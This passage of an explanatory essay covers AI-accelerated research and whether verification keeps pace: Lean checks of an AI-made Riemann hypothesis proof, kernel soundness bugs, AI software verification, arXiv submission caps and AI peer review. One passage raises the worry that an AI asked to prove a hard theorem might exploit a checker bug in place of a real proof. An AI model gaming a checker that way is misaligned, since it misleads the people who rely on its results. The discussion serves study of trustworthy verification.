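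Economists see similar limits in the whole economy. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. US economic growth nevertheless stayed at about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, attribute this to "weak links", essential tasks that machines have not taken over. In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as in the past. If AI makes the entire economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

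Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers, because it predicts earlier automation. The two disagree more about how long weak links will last than about whether they matter.

### Making the slow part smaller

AI may help to shrink the share h. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and trials. Instant thinking alone would make the project only 1.25 times faster. But if AI chose candidates so well that one in two drugs entering trials worked, rather than one in ten, a company would need an average of two trials for each success instead of ten. Automated laboratories could run all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. Simulations could replace some experiments, although scientists would still need real ones to find out where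 a simulation goes wrong.

Benjamin Jones finds that the number of research tasks AI can take over matters more than how well it does each one. If bottlenecks are as strong as he considers typical, AI must take over about half of all human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however intelligent it is. For example, AlphaFold greatly sped up one step in designing drugs, but Ryu notes in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* that slow experiments and clinical trials still limit the overall gain.

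Better choices also increase the number of discoveries more than they shorten the wait for each one. A company with better candidates might get five times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, leaving regulators with five times as many to assess. But if each trial depends on the result of the one before, ten five-year trials still take fifty years. Medicine could therefore produce more results than its evaluators can handle and still advance slowly on questions that require one long trial after another.

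### What AI had achieved by late 2026

Objections based on what AI cannot do have held up poorly. In August 2026, an article in Mapping Ignorance argued that AI cannot make itself smarter, because a model's parameters are fixed by the time people use it and it learns nothing from what it does. That may be true of a single model, but developers use each model to help build the next, and evaluators now measure how much this speeds up research inside AI laboratories. The article also denied that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, which is hard to maintain in mathematics after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

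Parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are also out of date. One reader objected almost at once that they were discussing the AI of July 2025, while the AI leaders they criticised were predicting something very different. One dated example is a model that was trained on ten million planetary orbits and predicted orbits very well without discovering the law of gravity. The example was a fair warning about that kind of model, but it is weak evidence about systems that can now prove famous conjectures.

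The bottleneck limit still applies. A proof needs no patients or factories, so h is close to zero in mathematics, and Benjamin Jones's model already allowed for enormous gains there and in software design. It predicted much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. The new proofs show that the sceptics underestimated how well machines would think, but they are little evidence that clinical trials will become shorter.

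The distinction between output and progress also still holds. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were famous, long-standing questions, which fits the finding that AI draws research towards known problems. Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained acceleration also remains reasonable, since a few extraordinary years could be the start of an explosion or the steep part of a curve that later flattens. His case is much stronger against a millionfold increase in intelligence than against a tenfold increase in results, but a tenfold increase would be enough to overwhelm many journals.

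Knowledge is therefore most likely to grow very quickly in fields where nearly all of the work is thinking. Mathematics is the clearest example, and it is also the field where machines can do the most checking.

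## Can machines be trusted to check machine-made proofs?

If checking can keep pace anywhere, it should be in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof appeared for the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the subject. No person had read it, so mathematicians had to rely on machine checking.

### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians who want a computer to check a proof mostly use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. This line of Lean states and proves the identity behind the sum of the odd numbers:

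```
theorem odd_step (n : ℕ) : n^2 + (2*n + 1) = (n + 1)^2 := by ring
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that n² + (2n + 1) equals (n + 1)² for every natural number n. The rest is the proof, which here tells Lean to run `ring`, a small program that rearranges algebra and writes out the detailed steps. Lean then passes those steps to its kernel, which accepts or rejects them. The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof resembles the routine type check that stops a programmer from adding a number to a word. Nobody needs to trust `ring`, or the person or AI that called it, because the kernel should reject any faulty step.

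The kernel accepts a few statements, called axioms, without proof. Lean has three standard ones. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is not empty, and the third makes related objects equal once they are grouped together. Anyone can add more, even an axiom stating that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and then use it to prove the hypothesis. A writer can also leave a gap by typing `sorry` where a proof should be. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and gaps show up on the same list, so both are easy to spot.

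Most proofs in Lean build on a shared library called Mathlib, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives as the main reason to use Lean. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A proof that needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib.

Until recently, translating a proof into this form took far too much work for most results. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI formally proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that this proof followed an account published in 1995. Mathematicians had no such account for the Riemann hypothesis.

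### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite if the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, this tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

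On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge thought it inappropriate to post anything so unreadable. He has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used. Referees had to start without an account from Alpöge of where the argument was delicate.

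### The four checks

Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, had set out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

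For the Riemann hypothesis, people answered all four within about a day.

The statement was the easy part to check because Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted before anyone had a proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude chose its wording, so neither could have made it easier to prove.

Compiling a proof means running Lean on every file to see whether it reports errors. A proof of this size needs an unusually powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Compiling also requires some caution, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code when compiled, which might in theory delete the user's files. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof at MIT on the day of its release.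 Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC.

The third question, whether the code proves the intended theorem, is less obvious. A file somewhere in the 17 million lines could redefine a symbol, so that a theorem that looked like the Riemann hypothesis meant something else. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate file that contained only the statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and imported nothing but Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared these statements, and everything they depend on, with what Alpöge's code had proved. One checked 51,692 definitions, lemmas and other declarations. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files the proof relied on were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

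To test whether the proof was valid, Sutherland first listed its axioms and found only the three standard ones. He then ran several checkers:

| Checker | What it is | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent kernel written in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Kernel written in Lean, partly modelled on the official one | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
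| con-leche | Kernel with its own proof of correctness | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Two of the checks ran into minor problems. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof, and a second run of Lean's own kernel, on a single exported file, was still unfinished that evening. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file, and the official kernel had accepted that file. The export contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the check.

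In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that he repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. Both he and Sutherland used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to run their checks, but Claude only started the programs. Ordinary deterministic software checked the proof, so Claude was not marking its own work. Anyone who doubts the results can download the exported proof and run the same checkers without AI.

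On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. Referees would normally have to argue about whether such problems are fatal, which nobody had to do for any step in Alpöge's proof.

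### The lines a person has to read

No checker can establish that the theorem it has confirmed is the one people care about. For the Riemann proof, somebody has to read nineteen lines of statements, roughly one in every 700,000 lines of the proof, and a list of axioms. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them one clause at a time.

The line for the hypothesis itself is the statement that, for any complex number s, if ζ(s) is zero and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Without the exclusion of negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) is zero and the real part of −2 is not ½. The exclusion of 1 rules out the artificial value that Lean gives the function there. This exclusion is unnecessary, since a proof in Lean shows that the statements with and without it are equivalent.

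Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of the zeta function, and the statements about these functions were original to the release. One concerns zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would have been false if it had also allowed a real part of 0, because some of these functions have a column of zeros there.

Mistakes of this kind are not very dangerous in a theorem that someone claims to have proved, because a false statement has no valid proof and the error comes to light when the proof fails. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose a careless definition restricted the Riemann hypothesis to zeros with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has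 no zeros there, so the theorem would be true, easy to prove and worthless, and every checker would accept it. Readers checking a statement should therefore look mainly for assumptions that exclude too much.

Even a short, familiar theorem statement can change meaning if the definitions it relies on change. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. It states the theorems in the same words but uses a later version of Mathlib, in which some of the definitions differ. Sutherland compared the two and said that nobody had formally checked whether they were equivalent. It would be surprising in this case if they were not.

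The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state formally because everything it mentions was already in Mathlib, whereas a formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, according to Xena. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions in the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. He writes that the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is decent evidence, since most wrong definitions would make the classification false, but it is odd to rely on a theorem's proof to establish what the theorem means.

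Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the main result. One of these papers claimed to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code's headline theorem was one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code stated the main result in these cases, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have been misled.

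### When the checker is wrong

The checks in November were so thorough partly because a false proof had passed a machine check that summer. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no gaps, even though it was wrong.

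Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes a bug in its kernel in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Mathematicians often define an object in terms of collections of similar objects, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these definitions into simpler ones, and in some cases the translation dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. Someone could have put nonsense in that part and used it to derive a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel would then have accepted a proof of any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a minimal example of the bug.

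More worryingly, nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel had missed, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug that, by coincidence, let through the kind of nonsense the disproof contained. Lean4lean's error was correlated with the official kernel's, because its author had copied that part of the design and so reproduced the same bug.

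The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was pessimistic about independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared using them to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He preferred a design that keeps much less in the kernel. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. So independent checkers do work most of the time, as long as they are kept up to date.

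Bugs can also lie outside the kernel. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean apparently approving a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in how Lean handled pieces of text, and Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, says that it affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, so a successful compilation was not enough, and it mattered that nanoda, which is written in another language, had accepted the exported proof.

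*Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) gives two reasons for the sudden interest in such bugs. AI models had become very good at finding them, and people had begun to wonder whether an AI told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug instead. The computer scientist Joachim Breitner had never seen an AI do this unless asked to. Still, a kernel that is safe against honest mistakes may not be safe against a capable system searching for its weaknesses, and the record of very few serious bugs comes from a time when hardly anyone was looking for them.

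He responded by building a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. He first tried to make a checker justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory, but the extra bookkeeping made this too slow. He then supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche and proved the checker consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning there are sets for which all of it is true. No sets can make a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept one. On Mathlib, it also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

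Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so trust in con-leche still depends on another checker. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A bug in the compiler that turned con-leche into a working program could also make it go wrong. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker called con-ron, and then proved that the translation follows the same method. To pass both checkers, a false proof would now have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching fault in Rust's.

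A false Riemann proof would have to get past all four of these programs. The Collatz episode showed that the checkers are not fully independent, but the weaknesses they shared are now known and repaired. The remaining ways for all four to be wrong require coincidences that are much less plausible than the theorem.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

Most AI-made results come with a written proof, but a machine can confirm a theorem without checking the written argument for it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

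Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at 0. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean confirmed the theorem, but someone who took this as a check of the original argument would have accepted the wrong factorisation.

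The Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem also differs from the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution to an equation, using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest results in the Lean code need five more, so they are weaker. The difference comes from an infinite series that both versions sum over a two-dimensional grid. The paper's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, where |k| is the distance from the centre, and the Lean code's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴. In two dimensions, any power above the second gives a finite sum, so the paper's sharper bound looks plausible, but Lean has not checked it. In another case, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's by a substantially different argument.

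Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. An AI that only has to produce a Lean proof that compiles gets no credit for following the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

They also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical passage has a faithful translation, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether a program ever stops. The result covers every passage anyone could write, including some built around unsolvable problems, so it is less discouraging than it sounds.

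In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. Meta had other AIs check whether the translations were faithful. But Bastounis and colleagues recount that when one Lean user went through a book in which Meta had counted 56% of the target statements as done, he could not find a single one without a fatal error. A kernel would not detect such errors, because a mistranslated statement may still be true. Checking whether a translation is faithful still relies on the judgment of AI models, which may share blind spots.

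Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version that could differ from the Lean code. The problem will arise as soon as people write one. Until then, the theorem rests entirely on that code, and readers should treat the argument in any summary as unchecked.

That does not make informal proofs preferable. After OpenAI's release in October, three of the papers that came without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches.

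### Proofs about programs

The same methods apply to software, where a theorem can state that a program never does a certain thing. Proving such theorems used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

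The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Such tests can find bugs but cannot rule them out, because an input of only four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values and real inputs are far longer. Claude turned the existing tests into formal statements and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test program crash with a memory error. Attackers often use such errors to take control of a computer. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

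Trying to prove the programs safe also revealed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Claude had to repair some of them before it could finish a proof, because a faulty program cannot be validly proved safe.

The proofs concern the compiled program, the instructions that the chip executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But each proof covers a library only as its test program uses it, and a different program might call the same library in a way that the test never does. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most servers and desktop computers. Extending the method is possible but harder. A week later, the security firm Zellic published what it believes to be the first proof of this kind for an entire ordinary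 x86 program running under Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

The largest gap is that a program can be free of memory errors and still do the wrong thing. A sorting program that always returns an empty list will never crash, and it even meets the requirement that its output be in order. Someone has to think to require that the output also contain the same items as the input. Most software has no document that sets out its requirements, but a published standard already did so for zlib, a compression method used almost everywhere, and Claude proved that the version in Linux follows that standard.

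Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, because proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells this kind of verification, so they have an interest in the claim, but the sorting example suggests that they are right. Experts had already agreed on a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can specify in one line what a web browser should do, and its users might not agree on a specification.

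### How far this supports the optimists

The optimists have been proved right about checking steps of formal reasoning. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof at about 7,500 declarations a second. The check needed a large computer but very little expert time, so more computing power made verification cheaper, contrary to what Catalini and colleagues assume. AI can also help check proofs that people find by hand. Taylor now uses it to verify his own papers in Lean and offers instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model.

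Proof checkers will need better engineering to handle larger libraries. Some Lean projects already exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion. The present way of running external checkers does not scale to that size. If time and storage grew in proportion to length, nanoda would need about 27 hours to check a billion lines, which is tolerable. But the exported proof would grow from 62 gigabytes to about 3.6 terabytes, which would be a problem for a checker that has to hold much of it in memory. Lean's developers are working on checking new material without rechecking everything else, which should help.

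Human attention is harder to expand, and formal proofs still need it for statements and definitions. But people can reuse this work. Once experts have agreed on a definition of the zeta function, every later theorem about the function can use it, so the human effort per theorem should fall as a trusted library grows. This argument fails if the library grows faster than anyone can vet it. More than 700 contributors spent years building Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. Tau Ceti, the AI-written library behind Axiom's classification theorem, had passed 3 million lines by October 2026 and was growing fast.

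Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation of mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a popular library would produce no error messages. Thousands of valid proofs could come to depend on it, all of them about something other than what their readers believed.

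## What happens where no machine can settle the answer?

A proof checker can confirm a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can confirm in the same way that a wealth tax would raise £10 billion or that a new teaching method works. In most fields, people decide whether to believe a paper by reading it, and occasionally by rerunning its code or repeating its experiment. Whether evaluation keeps up in these fields depends on how many competent readers they can find and how much of the readers' work AI can do.

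### More papers, more reviewers

AAAI, a large conference on AI, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. By headcount, the capacity to evaluate papers therefore grew faster than the number of papers, from about 1.6 papers per committee member to about one. (Each paper needs several reviews, so members still had several to write.)

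The conference could do this partly because 75,000 people had written the papers, and authors are the obvious people to recruit as reviewers. If the same authors each wrote twice as many papers, there would be nobody new to recruit. Recruiting more reviewers also doesn't ensure that they are experienced. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a trial of AI reviewing at the conference, describes an ever-wider pool of "potentially less experienced reviewers" working to tighter deadlines.

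The best evidence that individual authors now write more comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted how its wording differed from the originals, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) up to June 2024. Once an author's abstracts showed signs of AI use, that author's output rose relative to that of similar authors whose abstracts didn't. The increase was 36% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). It reached 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because AI made it easier for them to write in a foreign language.

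These figures may exaggerate the effect. An author can show signs of AI use only by posting a paper, so the month an author seems to adopt AI is likely to fall in a productive period. But the figures may also understate the effect of current tools, which can run analyses as well as help with writing. The tools of 2023 and early 2024 helped mainly with writing.

The evidence about quality is harder to interpret. This study is the source of the reversal described earlier, in which AI-assisted papers with more complex prose are less likely to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in referees' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, makes a similar point in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), saying that AI gives articles a "sheen" but "the underlying argument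 isn't quite there". The reversal compares papers with plainer and more complex prose within the same group, so it doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The measure of quality is also referees' opinions, so a study like this cannot detect whether overloaded referees have become worse judges.

AI may even have widened authors' reading. Those who adopted it cited more books, as well as newer and less famous papers.

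### What rationing can do

Volunteer moderators at arXiv reject papers that fall below a basic standard, but they do not referee the rest. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Annual growth therefore rose from about 10% to about 40%. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. It announced a cap, in force since 1 October, of two submissions per person in a calendar month and three active submissions at once.

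According to Gault (2026), arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers in late 2025 unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. These restrictions were not enough, and in May it announced year-long bans for people who submit AI "slop".

The cap addresses a real problem. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up so much of the moderators' time that everyone else's papers could be delayed by days or weeks. The cap may also draw on information that moderators lack. Authors usually know which of their papers are best, as in Achim's model of peer review, and a limit of two gives them a reason to send those first.

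The cap has not reduced total submissions. In October, arXiv received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month proves little, but a cap per person was never likely to limit the total by much. If 30,000 people each submitted two papers a month, arXiv would receive 60,000. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so five co-authors who take turns can post 120 papers a year. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns in this way.

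Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the growth of the scientific record to volunteers' free time and burdens the wrong people. A laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work has to hold one back, while a paper mill can rotate its submitters. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which discourages authors from submitting unusual ones. Avasthi would rather have machines check submissions, with faster treatment for papers linked to their raw data, code and working records. Honest authors already have such records, and faking them for hundreds of papers would be difficult. Such checking looks like a better long-term answer, and Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

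Rationing can also move the work elsewhere. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that one aim was to encourage their authors to distribute their work in other ways. Any who did sent their papers to somebody else's moderators. If every server and journal did the same, the papers would stay with their authors and nobody would count the backlog.

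### What AI reviewers find

In late 2025, AAAI tried adding machine reviewers, giving each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

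To measure what the system caught, Biswas and colleagues used an AI to plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, one at a time. They compared the full system with a review produced by a single prompt:

| Kind of planted flaw | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
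| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system was weakest at catching flaws in significance. The stage devoted to these flaws caught 53% of them, but some of those it caught never reached the final review.

In a survey, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors but thought they gave minor issues too much weight. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to respond, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, which may have made authors like them more.

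AI checkers have improved quickly since then. From January to April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026). Paying experts to review them all would have cost too much, so they tested how well AI checkers could find known errors. The best models of early 2025 caught about 30%. By February 2026 the best caught about 83%, and in July one caught 99%. The lowest price of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

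The 99% applies to papers with a single error of a catalogued kind. Checkers missed more when a paper contained several errors, as bad papers often do. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to identify papers that need no human review. This is a serious weakness because people in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues contributed most by examining the cases where the AI was least confident.

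AI can also expose mistakes by experts. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested models on unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have got several wrong, but when the researchers consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answers proved correct. Its final score was one wrong answer out of 50. The experts did not have to trust Astra's answers, because the disagreements showed them which solutions to re-examine. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, nobody would have had a reason to re-examine that solution.

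Masullo's 940-page draft proof is a more dramatic case. Torres recounts that readers using AI found problems in it within about eight hours. At ten minutes a page, a person would need about 157 hours to read the whole proof once. With AI, readers could search all of it in a day and then concentrate on the passages the models flagged. How much work this saves depends on how many false alarms they have to discard.

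### Verdicts and gaming

AI models have been worse at judging whether a paper is good enough to publish. In a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, following the conference's guidelines. Four accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

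This comparison is a little unfair. A conference has a limited number of places, but nobody gave the models a target acceptance rate. A sample with many accepted papers would also deserve a higher rate. A better test would check whether the models ranked the papers sensibly. Still, a reviewer who accepts every paper doesn't help an editor who has to choose 250 out of 1,000.

Some authors will also try to fool the AI reviewer. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) raises this problem, and some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would write to suit the AI instead of improving the science. An author can revise a draft until a popular checker flags nothing. Correcting the mistakes benefits everyone, but rewording a passage until the checker fails to detect the mistake may be less work. Assigning only human reviewers would not fully prevent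 this, because more than half of the researchers in a recent survey said they used AI tools while reviewing.

When papers are easy to produce, even an excellent checker will let some bad ones through. If it misses 1% of flawed papers, and its misses are independent, someone who submits 100 flawed papers has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

### An audit that needs auditing

In October 2026, an anonymous author published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of 138 papers by two economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. It lists 2,035 problems, 147 of them described as serious enough to change a headline number. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra examined each paper separately and recomputed its main figures from the authors' data. A third AI agent then tried to refute each complaint and discarded those it refuted. The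 economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the results on his blog shortly before the US midterm elections.

Some of the complaints are easy to check. One concerns a paper on a proposed British tax, which would top up what very rich households pay until it reached 2% of their wealth. The paper assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million already pays 0.2%. According to the audit, the study the paper cites assumes 1.2% for people worth up to £1 billion, and anyone can open that study to check. At 1.2%, a household with £500 million would pay £4 million in extra tax, not £9 million. The audit puts the total revenue at about £8 billion instead of £10 billion.

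Other complaints are disputes about assumptions. In one paper, Saez and Zucman treat shareholders as paying all corporate tax, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay part of it. Under the agencies' assumption, the top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points since 1950, compared with 13 points in the paper. Recomputing the figures can show how much the assumption matters but not which assumption is right.

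The audit found that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction exaggerate the papers' claims (703, against 19 that understate them). This may reflect bias by Saez and Zucman, or it may reflect how the audit worked. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim, and an error that makes a claim too weak hardly undermines it. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same audit on other economists, including opponents of wealth taxes.

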